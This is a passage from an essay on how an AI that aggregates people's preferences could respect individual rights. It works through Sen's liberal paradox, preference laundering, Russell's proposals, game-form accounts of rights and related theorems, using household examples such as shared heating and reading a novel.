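The proof depends on that ordering, which contains every preference that a right protects. It also contains every shared preference that counts, because a shared preference counts only if the liberal wants it counted, and she wants that only if it fits the ordering. Everything the group has to respect therefore belongs to one ordering, and an ordering can't contain a cycle. Such an ordering exists only if the rights can't conflict with one another, so the result doesn't help Ana and Ben when she wants her walls to match his and he wants his to be different.

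A liberal never has to withhold a preference about her own private matters, so in Suzumura's words she "need not die a martyr". But she needs to know who has which rights and what each of them wants. Suzumura therefore allows for passive liberals, who know only that they want to be liberal and let a well-informed umpire work out which of their preferences to withhold.

An AI could act as the umpire, but it would have more discretion than the word "umpire" suggests. Four states from the flat example in the proof of Sen's theorem illustrate this. In w, the flat is warm, Ana's walls are blue and Ben's are white. State x is the same, except that the flat is cold. In y, the flat is cold and both have white walls. In z, the flat is warm, Ana's walls are blue and Ben's are green.

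Both flatmates prefer w to x and y to z. Ana's right puts x above y, and Ben's puts z above w. Suzumura worked through this case using letters for the options and found that the outcome depends on which shared preference is dropped. If the umpire drops the preference for y over z, the result is z, a warm flat where each has the colour they chose. If it drops the preference for w over x, the result is x, and the flat stays cold although both would rather have it warm with the same walls. Suzumura's definition permits either, because it lets a liberal's ordering include "further arbitrary additions" beyond what the rights require. An AI would need a further instruction telling it to drop shared preferences about private matters before those about the heating.

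Suzumura also showed how bad the wrong choice could be. Suppose that Ben is disabled, and that everyone agrees he is worse off than Ana in all four states. He likes x least, so x is the worst outcome for the person who is already worst off. Suzumura therefore offered another remedy, which keeps the full Pareto principle but suspends a person's right to one state over another when the other is at least as good for whoever is worst off. Ana's right to x over y then lapses, and the group chooses y. That helps Ben, but Ana's bedroom is painted white because he dislikes blue.

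Suzumura proved a parallel theorem for rights of Gibbard's kind, which cover every setting but protect only unconditional preferences. His example is the pair who each like one colour for themselves whatever the other has, but care more about imposing that colour on the other. Gibbard's waivers left each of them with a colour they disliked. If either of them is a liberal, each gets the colour they prefer, and here it doesn't matter which ordering the umpire uses.

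### One tolerant person and one intolerant person

In a large population, Sen's condition is easy to meet. Suppose each of the 10,000 people in Ruth's town has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a liberal, independently of the others. The chance that the town has at least one liberal is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The duty rule requires the AI to act on whatever everyone wants, but one liberal can release it from that duty for any shared preference that conflicts with somebody's rights.

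Under the requirement rule, the town's size hurts Ruth's chances, because somebody will almost certainly object to her novel. One liberal isn't enough, since the AI may act only after every objector gives way.

Even if everyone withheld these objections, the AI would need a different version of the rule, because withholding an objection isn't the same as agreeing. If the AI waits until everyone has said yes, a person's silence blocks Ruth as effectively as an objection. The rule would have to let the AI act unless someone objects because of a preference that counts.

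The larger difficulty is that Carl wants his objection to count. Sen's proposal is easy to accept because Lewd agrees to have his preference left out, but the requirement rule fails Ruth unless the AI also ignores people who haven't agreed to this. It hardly matters how many such people there are, though experiments on paternalism suggest that the number isn't small.

### Reasons to ignore an objection

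Most arguments for ignoring preferences began as replies to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total of satisfied preferences or happiness. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) describes Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that dislikes even knowing that a small minority lives among them. If the majority is large enough, utilitarianism favours removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real bigots never care enough to outweigh the suffering they cause. Chang answers that there could be enough bigots to outweigh it anyway. If expulsion harms each victim a thousand times as much as it benefits each bigot, the total benefit exceeds the total harm once there are 1,001 bigots per victim.

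Sen's example, which Chang retells, compares two states. In one, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. Each person's utility is the same in both states, so anyone who sees a moral difference must be considering something besides the amounts of utility, such as where the enjoyment comes from.

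These examples concern rules that add up benefits. Under the requirement rule, nobody could expel the minority, because its members would object. But a bigot could also veto anything the AI might do for the minority, even if he were the only bigot in the country.

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in a 1977 essay that the sum should exclude some preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His reason was that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

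The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between *personal preferences*, about what one has or does oneself, and *external preferences*, about what other people have or do. Suppose a town votes between building a pool and a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins 55 to 45, though more people would use the theatre. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since the swimmers' wishes count once through their own votes and again through their admirers' votes.

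Dworkin's deeper complaint applies to a unanimity rule, even though the rule can't count anyone twice because it doesn't add up preferences. He thought a government fails to treat people as equals if someone loses a good because others think less of her or her way of life, and Ruth loses her novel for that reason.

In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Robert Goodin called the removal of objectionable preferences *laundering preferences*. He argued that people often have preferences about their own preferences, and so may have reasons to want some of them ignored. For example, a man may feel envious and wish he didn't. This argument brings the idea closer to Sen's voluntary version, but it gives no reason to ignore Carl's disgust if he endorses it on reflection. Goodin also replied to the suspicion that looking at motives means abandoning people's own point of view. Chang reports that he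 counted facts about why people want things as facts about their utilities too.

### Russell's advice for machines

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has applied Harsanyi's idea to AI design. He wants machines to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems for a machine whose actions affect more than one person, and cites Harsanyi's essay. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), his answer is to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy.

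A simple model of the kind Russell uses in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains why pride and envy belong with sadism. Let Carl's utility be his own well-being plus c times Ruth's:

U = w_Carl + c × w_Ruth

If c is positive, he cares about her, and if it is negative, he wants her to suffer. Now suppose he is also envious, and loses e for every unit by which she is better off than he is. Then

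U = w_Carl + c × w_Ruth − e × (w_Ruth − w_Carl) = (1 + e) × w_Carl + (c − e) × w_Ruth

If Carl's affection for Ruth is c = 0.3 and his envy is e = 0.5, the weight he puts on her well-being is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. He behaves as if he felt a little malice towards her, although he is both fond of her and envious of her. If the machine sets this weight to zero, it ignores his affection as well as his envy. To remove only the envy, it would have to measure each one separately, but his choices between levels of well-being reveal only the difference between them.

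Russell has also suggested limiting the weight of some preferences instead of excluding them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that your right to life outweighs someone's religious belief that requires killing you, which puts "an upper bound on the weight" of such beliefs. This limit works for a machine that weighs preferences against one another, but it has no effect under the requirement rule, where an objection with any weight is a veto. The AI must therefore either ignore Carl completely or obey him.

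People can gain from hostile preferences even when those preferences don't block everything. Suppose an AI has £2,000 to share among ten people and needs all of them to agree. Nine just want money. The tenth resents each pound the others get as much as he enjoys a pound of his own, so he will agree only if he gets more than the other nine together. He gets more than £1,000 because he is spiteful. If the AI ignored his resentment, it could give everyone £200. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a much worse case, in which a few fanatics want the AI to hurt everyone they regard as a heretic. As in the extortion that Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023, the threat gives them power over everybody else, and they would lose that power if the AI gave no weight to their wish to hurt people.

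*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and claims that in a large group, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone. If so, no action would be acceptable to everyone. The claim may be too strong, because people with hostile preferences can sometimes be bought off, like the man with his £1,000. But among billions of people, a few would probably refuse any price.

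A developer could also try to keep the AI from becoming spiteful during training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that might select for spite. The filter would affect the AI's own dispositions, but the AI would still have to decide what to do about a spiteful neighbour.

### One ranking, several motives

Russell's proposal wouldn't necessarily help Ruth. Carl thinks obscenity degrades her, and he would say he objects for her own good. He doesn't want her to suffer, so excluding malice and envy would leave his objection in place. The AI would need something as broad as Dworkin's distinction to ignore it.

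Even the men in Sen's story have different motives in different tellings. In the version told so far, Lewd relishes Prude's discomfort. In Suzumura's, Lewd wants to educate a reactionary, and Prude is afraid of how Lewd might behave after reading the book. The rankings are identical in both. If the AI excludes only malice, it breaks the cycle in the first telling and leaves it intact in the second. Here is how the two filters would treat several motives:

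| Preference | Exclude malice and envy | Exclude all external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd enjoys Prude's discomfort | ignored | ignored |
| Lewd hopes to educate Prude | counts | ignored |
| Carl thinks the novel degrades Ruth | counts | ignored |
| Ruth's friends want her to enjoy her evening | counts | ignored |
| Carl fears that Ruth's stored petrol will burn down the building | counts | counts |

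Carl's fear of fire counts under both filters because it concerns his own safety. But once people learn that fear counts and disgust doesn't, they have a reason to describe their disgust as fear. Carl could claim that novels like Ruth's attract burglars. He could also say, sincerely, that he enjoys his own flat less when he knows what is going on next door. That sounds like a personal preference, but it exists only because of an external one. An AI that filtered motives would have to judge such claims for every objector, which would require a lot of either trust or surveillance.

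The broad filter excludes even kind wishes about other people. Suppose a man is trapped in a mine, and everyone in town wants the AI to rescue him. All the wishes except his own are external. If the AI ignores them, only his preference counts. Sen's weak form of the Pareto principle applies only when everyone has a preference that counts, so the AI would have no duty to save him.

A designer could fix this with the strong Pareto principle, which ranks one state above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The trapped man's own wish is then enough, and so is Ruth's wish for her novel. In the book example, only Lewd's wish to read and Prude's wish not to read would remain, and b satisfies both. Consistent individual rankings produce a consistent combined ranking under this principle, so no cycle can form. The filter would protect private choices without a separate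 list of rights.

But suppose the rescue costs each resident £10, and all of them are glad to pay. Their willingness comes from an external preference, while their wish to keep the £10 is personal. Once the AI filters out external preferences, it finds 9,999 objections, even though nobody opposes the rescue. Under the requirement rule, it would have to leave the man in the mine.

One way to keep the good wishes is to let the person they concern decide. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that anyone should oppose an AI that adopts preferences about her without giving her meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. If Ruth had that influence, she could accept her friends' wishes and reject Carl's, and the man in the mine would certainly accept the town's. The AI wouldn't have to work out anybody's motives. But a factory owner might use the same power to reject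 his neighbours' complaints about smoke, arguing that they are preferences about his factory. The designer would again have to decide which matters belong to whom.

Excluding preferences by subject seems more workable than excluding them by motive. An exemption for private reading leaves out Carl's view of Ruth's novel, whether it comes from malice, love or religion. Some spiteful preferences would still count, such as his opposition to a new library because she would enjoy it. But anyone can check whether a request falls under the exemption without establishing what Carl feels.

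A designer who leaves some preferences out gives up part of unanimity's appeal, which was that she didn't have to judge anyone's wishes. People whose strongest convictions don't count may also have less reason to accept the AI. This is a serious drawback, but without some filter the same people would decide what everyone else may read.

### When everyone would prefer something else

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold universally. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell concluded instead that we should be suspicious of any principle that can violate it, including liberal rights. They claimed that every standard of social welfare that depends on anything besides people's utilities will sometimes favour making everybody worse off.

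Their argument needs only a few steps. Suppose that in state F Ruth chooses her own books, and in state G a committee chooses them for her. Each person, including Ruth, has the same utility in both. A principle that gives her liberty weight for its own sake must rank F above G. Now add a penny to everyone's wealth in G. Everyone prefers this improved G to F. But if the principle gives liberty more than trivial weight, a penny each can't make up for its loss, so the principle still ranks F higher, contrary to what everyone prefers.

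Kaplow and Shavell found this damaging because nobody gains from the principle in such a case, not even the person it is supposed to protect. Chang connects their point with an older accusation that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship", which means following a rule for its own sake. One can fairly ask for whose sake the AI leaves the book with Lewd, since Prude and Lewd would both rather have Prude read it.

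Chang replied that any plausible theory of fairness includes several principles and an order of priority among them. Such a theory can put the Pareto principle first and use fairness only where people's preferences conflict, so that fairness helps determine whose interests prevail but never makes everyone worse off. In the example, the theory ranks F above G when each person has the same utility in both, but ranks G above F as soon as everyone has an extra penny in G. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a tiny change in people's circumstances can't cause such a jump in the ranking. Chang's own proposals violate some standard conditions on social welfare functions, but he argues that those conditions are too strict because they exclude plausible moral theories.

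This shows that accepting the Pareto principle doesn't commit anyone to caring about utility alone. It is less useful to someone who wants firm rights, since an extra penny for everyone is enough to outweigh Ruth's liberty. Chang also doesn't refute Sen's theorem. The rights in his theory are alienable and give way to unanimous preferences, so the theory gives up minimal liberty. He assumes the Pareto principle to find out what follows from it, and doesn't defend it as a universal rule.

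A more direct answer to Kaplow and Shavell is that "everyone prefers" and "everyone would be better off" can mean different things. If we count only what each man gets in his own life, both do best when Lewd reads, because Lewd has a book he enjoys and Prude doesn't have to open it. Lewd's reading would leave both worse off than Prude's only if satisfying a wish about the other man's reading is a benefit, which someone who launders preferences denies. Kaplow and Shavell's objection is much stronger when the shared preference isn't meddlesome. This answer wouldn't justify an umpire leaving Ana and Ben in a cold flat because it dropped the wrong preference.

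### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Besides meddlesome preferences, a designer might leave out preferences about risky choices. The two men who both want a duel agree only because each overrates his own chances. To avoid acting on such agreement, the AI could apply the Pareto principle only to choices without risk, where beliefs about probabilities make no difference. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) combines a Pareto principle restricted in this way with a condition on liberty.

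In his model, a planner ranks gambles on behalf of a group. A person needn't settle on one probability of rain, say, but may find some probabilities more plausible than others. A number c(p) measures how implausible she finds a probability p, and it is 0 for the ones she finds most plausible. She considers gamble f at least as good as gamble g if, for every p,

expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g

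A large c(p) makes this easy to satisfy, so probabilities that she finds far-fetched rarely affect her judgment.

Nakamura's liberty condition covers gambles that matter to only one person, such as gambles over the colour of her shirt. If she considers one of these gambles at least as good as another, the planner must agree. His limited Pareto principle covers outcomes that are certain. If everyone considers one of these outcomes at least as good as another, the planner must agree. He also assumes that each person prefers some outcome to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two.

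From these conditions he proves that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant, and that for every person i and every p,

c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ × cᵢ(p)

where c₀ is the planner's own measure of implausibility and αᵢ is the person's weight. The planner must find some probability most plausible, so c₀ is 0 there. Anyone with a positive weight must then have a c of 0 at the same probability. If no probability is most plausible to everyone, the planner has to give someone a weight of zero, even if their beliefs differ only slightly. Nakamura derives the same restriction from the full Pareto principle, so limiting it to certain outcomes gains nothing once he adds the liberty condition.

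A simpler case with exact probabilities shows the source of the problem. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 30 per cent. Ana wants an umbrella for her walk, even though a sun hat on a dry day would be worth 1.5 times as much to her as an umbrella on a wet one. Ben wants a sun hat, even though an umbrella on a wet day would be worth 1.5 times as much to him as a hat on a dry one. An AI must put the chance of rain at 60 per cent or more to rank Ana's options as she does, and at 40 per cent or less to rank Ben's as he does, so no single estimate lets it do both.

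The AI can still meet the liberty condition by giving Ben a weight of zero. It then treats his hat and umbrella as equally good, and the condition requires only that it treat the hat as at least as good. This condition is much weaker than Sen's, which would require the AI to rank the hat strictly above the umbrella because Ben prefers it.

Nobody in this model meddles, because the liberty condition applies only where everyone else is indifferent. The conflict comes from using one set of beliefs to rank everybody's gambles. Eric Danan and colleagues had earlier used a simpler model of uncertain beliefs and got a positive result by applying the Pareto principle only where people's tastes agree. Nakamura explains why that approach doesn't carry over well to his model, and leaves open whether another reasonable restriction would work. An AI that just gave Ana the umbrella and Ben the hat they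 asked for wouldn't need to decide how likely rain was.

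## Rights as limits on what may be decided

When Ana asks for an umbrella and Ben for a sun hat, an AI can hand over both without ranking anything. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought individual rights in general should work this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he rejected the idea that a right gives its holder a say in how society ranks possible states of affairs.

For Nozick, rights limit what individuals, groups and governments may do to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that people have these rights even without a social contract. Nozick called such limits *side constraints* because they restrict how people may pursue their goals and are not goals themselves. If Ruth has a right that nobody burn her books, a government may not burn them even to stop an arsonist from burning the books of two other people.

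In Nozick's account, a person who exercises a right fixes some features of the world. If he has the right to live in Massachusetts or New York and chooses Massachusetts, he rules out every outcome in which he lives in New York. Society can then use a social ranking to choose among the remaining outcomes, "if there are any choices left to make" (quoted by Suzumura).

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Prude chooses not to read his, and Lewd chooses to read his. If nothing else is left to decide, only one state remains, in which Lewd reads and Prude doesn't. Both men would prefer that only Prude read, but their choices have ruled that state out. Nozick therefore applies the Pareto principle only to the states that remain. Sen also restricted the principle, but his remedy, unlike Nozick's, requires someone to decide which preferences count.

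The economist M. J. Farrell proposed something similar in 1976. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes his objection that a liberal wouldn't ask society to make Ruth decisive over two states that differ only in her private affairs, but would say that there is no social choice to make between them. Farrell puts such states into one group, lets society choose among the groups, and leaves the choice within each group to private decisions. If Ana and Ben's flat can be warm or cold and each bedroom white or blue, there are eight states but only two groups, warm and cold.

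Ranking the groups can be difficult, though. If Ana wants the flat warm only when Ben's walls are white, she can't choose between "warm" and "cold" without guessing how he will paint.

### Rights as permitted actions

Later writers made Nozick's idea precise with *game forms*. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. It doesn't include the players' preferences, and adding them turns it into a game. Peter Gärdenfors (1981), Robert Sugden (1985), and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) all described rights in this way or a closely related one. A person with a right may choose any of her permitted actions, and everyone else has to keep to theirs.

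Bob may invite Alice to his party or not, and if he does, she may accept or decline. She may not force him to invite her at gunpoint. Neither of them is decisive over whether she comes, but both have rights. Likewise, in a version of Edwin's story that Gotoh and colleagues use, he may propose marriage or not, and the woman may accept or refuse. So game forms cover rights over shared choices, which Sen's test leaves out.

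Game forms can also represent rights that don't depend on what their holder wants. For example, the police may not arrest a man without a warrant even if he wants to be arrested and become a martyr. Sen's condition represents this right badly because it ties a right to its holder's preference between two states.

### Free to choose but not decisive

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued that a person can be completely free to choose her own shirt without being decisive in Sen's sense. Their example has the same rankings as Ana and Ben's walls, in which one person wants to match and the other wants to differ. Each person owns a white shirt and a blue one. They dress at the same time, and neither knows what the other prefers or will wear.

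| | Ben wears white | Ben wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wears white | her best, his third | her worst, his second |
| Ana wears blue | her third, his best | her second, his worst |

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. White could give Ana her worst outcome, while blue gives her at least her third-best, so she wears blue. By the same reasoning, Ben wears white.

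Ana now wishes she had worn white, and the state in which she did differs from the actual one only in her own shirt. If she were decisive over those two states, society could not end up in the actual one. But nobody interfered with her choice, so it is hard to see how anyone violated her right.

Giving Ana more of Sen's rights widens the gap between those rights and the ordinary right to choose a shirt. If she were decisive over her shirt whatever Ben wore, her preference for matching would rule out both states in which the shirts differ. Choosing a shirt doesn't give anyone that power. If Ana wears white, she rules out the two states in which she wears blue, but she can't guarantee a match because Ben may still wear blue.

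Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, find a deeper problem. A social choice rule has to give the same result whenever people's rankings stay the same. But if Ana and Ben hope for the best instead of playing safe, both wear white. The outcome changes even though nobody's ranking has changed and nobody has lost any freedom.

The example depends on Ana's ignorance. If Ben owned only a white shirt and she knew it, she would wear white, and both accounts of her right would agree. An AI that told each of them what the other was wearing would remove that ignorance, but then they might keep changing shirts. Still, the 1992 paper makes a good case that most rights have this structure, because a person's action usually settles only part of what she cares about. For example, Alice can decide whether to go to Bob's party without knowing who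 else will be there.

In a game form, two people's rights no longer contradict each other when one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Both can choose, and one of them ends up disappointed. However, rights still conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Painting two houses

Suppose Alice and Bob live next door to each other and dislike each other. Alice may paint her house blue or red, and Bob may paint his green or yellow. She prefers blue for her own house, but cares more that his be yellow, which he hates. He prefers green for his own, but cares more that hers be red, which she hates. If 3 stands for a person's best outcome and 0 for the worst, with Alice's number first, the game is:

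| | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice paints blue | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice paints red | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Bob paints his house green, Alice gets 1 from painting hers blue and 0 from painting it red. If he paints his yellow, she gets 3 from blue and 2 from red. Blue is therefore her *dominant strategy*, an action that is best for her whatever he does. Green is Bob's dominant strategy for the same reason. So Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green, although both would prefer a red house and a yellow one.

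Nobody here has violated anyone's freedom or chosen in ignorance. The outcome also respects Sen's kind of right, since neither person would rather have the other colour on their own house. But it still violates the Pareto principle, so redefining rights as actions makes no difference in this case. A contract could get them to red and yellow, but it would have the same difficulties as Prude and Lewd's.

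The example generalises to any two people who each have a free choice between two options, one with Alice's preferences and the other with Bob's. If everyone else prefers red and yellow to blue and green, the whole society agrees on a state that free choice doesn't reach. Unlike Sen's proof, this argument assumes that people play their dominant strategies, but it would be odd for a defence of liberty to depend on people doing otherwise.

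Gotoh and colleagues report that several natural versions of Sen's result return when rights are modelled as game forms. They credit Pattanaik's 1996 work and a 1997 paper by Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes*. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, who favoured game forms as a better description of rights, had already written that they expected the conflict to persist under virtually every plausible concept of rights.

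### Sen's reply

Sen accepted that procedures matter to liberty. Suzumura and his co-authors, crediting Sen, note that a man who always chooses vegetarian food has lost something if someone serves him the same meal without asking. An AI that perfectly predicted everyone's choices and acted on them would satisfy Sen's original condition, even though nobody would have chosen anything.

Sen denied that liberty is only a matter of procedures. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated with the proper rites, which he can't perform himself. Defenders of game forms answer that someone else can act for him, doing what he would have chosen. This seems right, but it brings his preferences back into the account of his right, because his relatives can't honour it without knowing what he wanted.

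In his 1992 reply, Sen also asked how a society decides which actions to permit. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote (quoted by Gotoh and colleagues). One game form lets people smoke in a shared room, and another lets a non-smoker forbid it. Both are valid game forms, so to choose between them we have to consider outcomes, such as how the smoke affects the non-smoker.

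Pattanaik and Xu, who favour game forms for many rights, concede much of this in their discussion of freedom. A person with many possible actions has little freedom if the outcome is the same whatever she does. For example, a prisoner with fifty buttons to press is no freer than a prisoner with none if the buttons aren't connected to anything.

Sen's reply shows that an account of liberty has to consider outcomes, but not that the right way to do so is to make people decisive over pairs of states. The shirt example is good evidence that it isn't.

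### When more freedom means more efficiency

One recent result seems to suggest instead that freedom and the Pareto principle are in harmony. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) studies rules that select an outcome based on people's reported preferences, and considers only *strategy-proof* rules, under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

Their main concept is a person's *menu*, the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. Her *freedom* is her menu of outcomes relevant to her, and her *power over others* is her menu of outcomes relevant to them. If a rule gives each person the shirt she asks for, and nobody cares what anyone else wears, Ana's menu contains every shirt on offer and she has no power over Ben. In a two-way vote, a person's menu contains both results only if her vote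 would change the result.

One rule gives a person at least as much freedom as another if, whatever others report, her menu under the first contains her menu under the second. Basteck and Lojkine prove that one strategy-proof rule gives everyone at least as much freedom as another, and someone more, exactly when it leaves everyone at least as well off in every case and someone better off in some case. A strategy-proof rule is *constrained efficient* if no other strategy-proof rule makes someone better off in some case and no one worse off in any. By their result, this holds exactly when no other strategy-proof rule gives someone more freedom while giving everyone else at least as much.

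A strategy-proof rule always gives a person her favourite item on her menu, since otherwise she would gain by misreporting, so adding items can't make her worse off. Now suppose a new rule is at least as good for her in every case, but her old menu included a blue shirt and her new one doesn't. If the blue shirt were her favourite, she would have got it under the old rule but couldn't get it under the new one, which contradicts the assumption. This step requires that any outcome relevant to her could be her favourite.

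The example of the two houses shows that the theorem doesn't overturn Sen's. If each person has a favourite colour for each house, whatever the colour of the other one, as Alice and Bob do, then letting each paint their own house is strategy-proof. Could another strategy-proof rule do at least as well for both in every case, and also give them red and yellow when they have the preferences in the table?

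Suppose a second Bob would most like Alice's house red and his own yellow. If each paints their own house, Alice and this second Bob get blue and yellow, which is her favourite outcome, so the new rule has to give them the same. But the second Bob could then report the first Bob's preferences and get red and yellow, his own favourite, so the new rule would not be strategy-proof. The same argument applies to other combinations of colours, so free painting is constrained efficient. By the theorem, it also gives Alice and Bob as much freedom as possible, but they still end up with an outcome that both like less than another.

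Basteck and Lojkine point out that a dictatorship also maximises freedom in their sense, because any alternative takes something from the dictator. The theorem also doesn't cover Ana and Ben's shirts, since neither has a shirt that is best whatever the other wears. It does give a designer some reassurance, because if an AI's rule is strategy-proof but another strategy-proof rule could serve people better, then the AI's rule narrows somebody's choices more than it needs to.

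### Taking private matters off the agenda

An AI built on Nozick's view would not decide certain matters. It wouldn't rank Ruth's reading against her not reading, or ask Carl whether he agreed. It would decide the remaining matters, such as where to build the library, and for those it could follow the requirement rule, the duty rule or both.

This effectively combines the private exemption with the narrower duty rule suggested earlier, which doesn't apply to private affairs. The AI doesn't interfere with Lewd's reading unless he and Prude ask it to carry out a deal.

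Treating rights as limits rules out every improvement that would require changing somebody's private affairs without being asked. For Alice and Bob the loss hardly seems to matter, because red and yellow is better only because it satisfies two grudges. The loss is greater when the shared preference is kind or practical. Suppose every household in a street would like all the houses to be white, but each slightly prefers its own to stand out. Left alone, they get a street that nobody likes. The AI could offer to organise an agreement, but a household that refused to sign could still paint its house orange.

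Even with this limit, the AI may not come to rest. Suppose Ana and Ben each control their own bedroom window, and the AI controls the heating and must act when both agree. Each likes an open window when the heating is on and a closed one when it is off. With both windows closed, they agree that the heating should be on. With both open, they agree that it should be off, because the heat is going to waste. Then the following happens:

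1. The heating is on, so Ana opens her window, and then Ben opens his.
2. Both now want the heating off, and the AI turns it off.
3. Each closes their window against the cold.
4. Both want the heating on again, and the AI turns it on.

Ana and Ben each object when the other opens a window, so neither has circular preferences. The AI has never ranked states by whether the windows are open, but it reacts to the windows, and Ana and Ben react to the heating.

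Nozick's account avoids this because people make their private choices first, and collective choice then selects among the options that remain. The AI could ask everyone to decide about their windows by ten o'clock, then set the heating and allow no changes until morning. Ana would then lie awake in a warm room, not allowed to open her window. A game form has to specify when people may act as well as what they may do, and any deadline limits a right to some extent.

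### Who writes the list?

Somebody has to decide which matters the AI leaves alone. Farrell admitted that his grouping of states "sounds purely formal, but in practice may be anything but formal". He expected a lasting political fight over how much to leave to individuals.

One answer is to let people rank rules as well as results. In *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996) propose a framework in which people rank pairs, each consisting of a social state and the decision procedure that produced it. Ruth could then prefer "no novel, and I chose not to read it" to "no novel, because it was forbidden". Gotoh and colleagues use such rankings to study how a society might choose its rights before anyone knows what people's preferences will be. They identify conditions under which a method can follow unanimous preferences about these pairs, have no dictator, and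 give each person complete control of her purely personal matters.

This is a real possibility result, but it assumes people already agree that some actions are private. The model separates "non-controversially private" actions, such as choosing a shirt or a sleeping position, from actions that involve others, such as smoking in a public place. Carl doesn't accept that Ruth's reading is private in the way that choosing a shirt is.

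The rule for changing the list also matters. If the AI needs everyone's agreement to change it, the original list is the default, and Carl can permanently block adding Ruth's reading if it was left off. If a majority can change the list, unpopular tastes are at risk again.

Even so, deciding about kinds of action in advance has an advantage over deciding about one book at a time. Carl would be voting on whether anyone, including himself, may read what they like at home. He might still vote to restrict Ruth, but he would have to accept the same limit on himself. The protection is weaker when a rule is general only in its wording, such as a ban on obscene novels, which would apply to Carl too but take away nothing he wants to read.

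### Punishing people for using their rights

A right to choose a religion gives little protection if an employer can dismiss people for their choice. The employer may still dismiss a worker for laziness, so the same physical action is permitted for one reason and forbidden for another. Pattanaik and Xu argue that many rights depend on reasons in this way, and that a game form that lists only physical actions leaves this out.

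They suggest permitting or forbidding whole plans instead. An employer could plan to dismiss the worker whether he is a Hindu or a Muslim, or to keep him in either case, but could not plan to dismiss him if he is a Hindu and keep him if he is a Muslim. The same approach would forbid Carl from adopting a plan to play his trumpet only when Ruth reads, though to enforce this an AI would have to know what he would have done if she had not been reading.

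An unlawful plan doesn't always violate somebody's right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out alone, and a husband who will punish his wife if she does. She stays at home. If staying at home is worth 100 to her and going out unpunished is worth 40, she would stay at home even without his plan. If going out unpunished is worth 120 and going out punished is worth 10, she stays at home because of the threat. They think he violates her right only in the second case, though they remain uneasy about the first because her preferences may change.

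An AI that only checked whether anyone had broken a rule could miss this difference. It could also miss threats that are never carried out because they work. The game form doesn't include people's preferences, but judging whether people were free to use it may require knowing what they wanted.

### Does helping one person decide for others?

If Ruth depends on the AI to fetch her novel, a right that only forbids interference isn't enough for her to get it. The designer also has to give her a *positive right*, which requires someone to do something for her, as a creditor's right requires the debtor to pay.

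Whether the AI's help decides anything for Carl depends on what it takes from him. If there are plenty of copies, Carl can still choose from the same books after Ruth takes a novel. But suppose there is only one copy each of three novels, and Ruth chooses before Carl, who chooses before Ben. Carl and Ben both like the first novel best and the second next. If Ruth takes the first novel, Carl gets the second, and if she takes any other, he gets the first. Her freedom to choose therefore also gives her power over which novel he gets, even if neither cares what the other reads.

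No rule for sharing out such goods removes this power entirely without a sacrifice elsewhere. Basteck and Lojkine consider rules that give each person one object, leave no improvement that everyone would accept, and can't be manipulated by a group acting together. With four or more people, no such rule can both keep each person's power over any other to a minimum and give everyone an unrestricted choice in at least some circumstances. The single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is partly a problem of this kind. Pattanaik and Xu call it a classic allocation problem and doubt that separate private choices are the right way to model it. An AI's time may also be scarce, in which case the decision to help Ruth first is also a decision about everyone else in the queue.

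The measure of power doesn't settle Carl's complaint, though, because it treats any outcome he could care about as relevant to him. If we allow all preferences, Ruth's novel counts as power over him even when the library has a thousand copies. As with Sen's test, we first have to decide that offence doesn't count.

Some AI researchers have looked for a line that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is private. In a series of essays that began in 2022, Andrew Critch proposed paying more attention to *boundaries*, meaning something like the membranes that separate living things from their surroundings, physically or cognitively. A rule against crossing these boundaries would be close to Nozick's side constraints. It would favour Ruth, since her reading doesn't enter Carl's flat, body or mind. But the rule doesn't by itself permit the AI to help her without his agreement. A designer could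 combine it with the requirement rule, and the AI would then cross no one's boundaries but still refuse to fetch the book.

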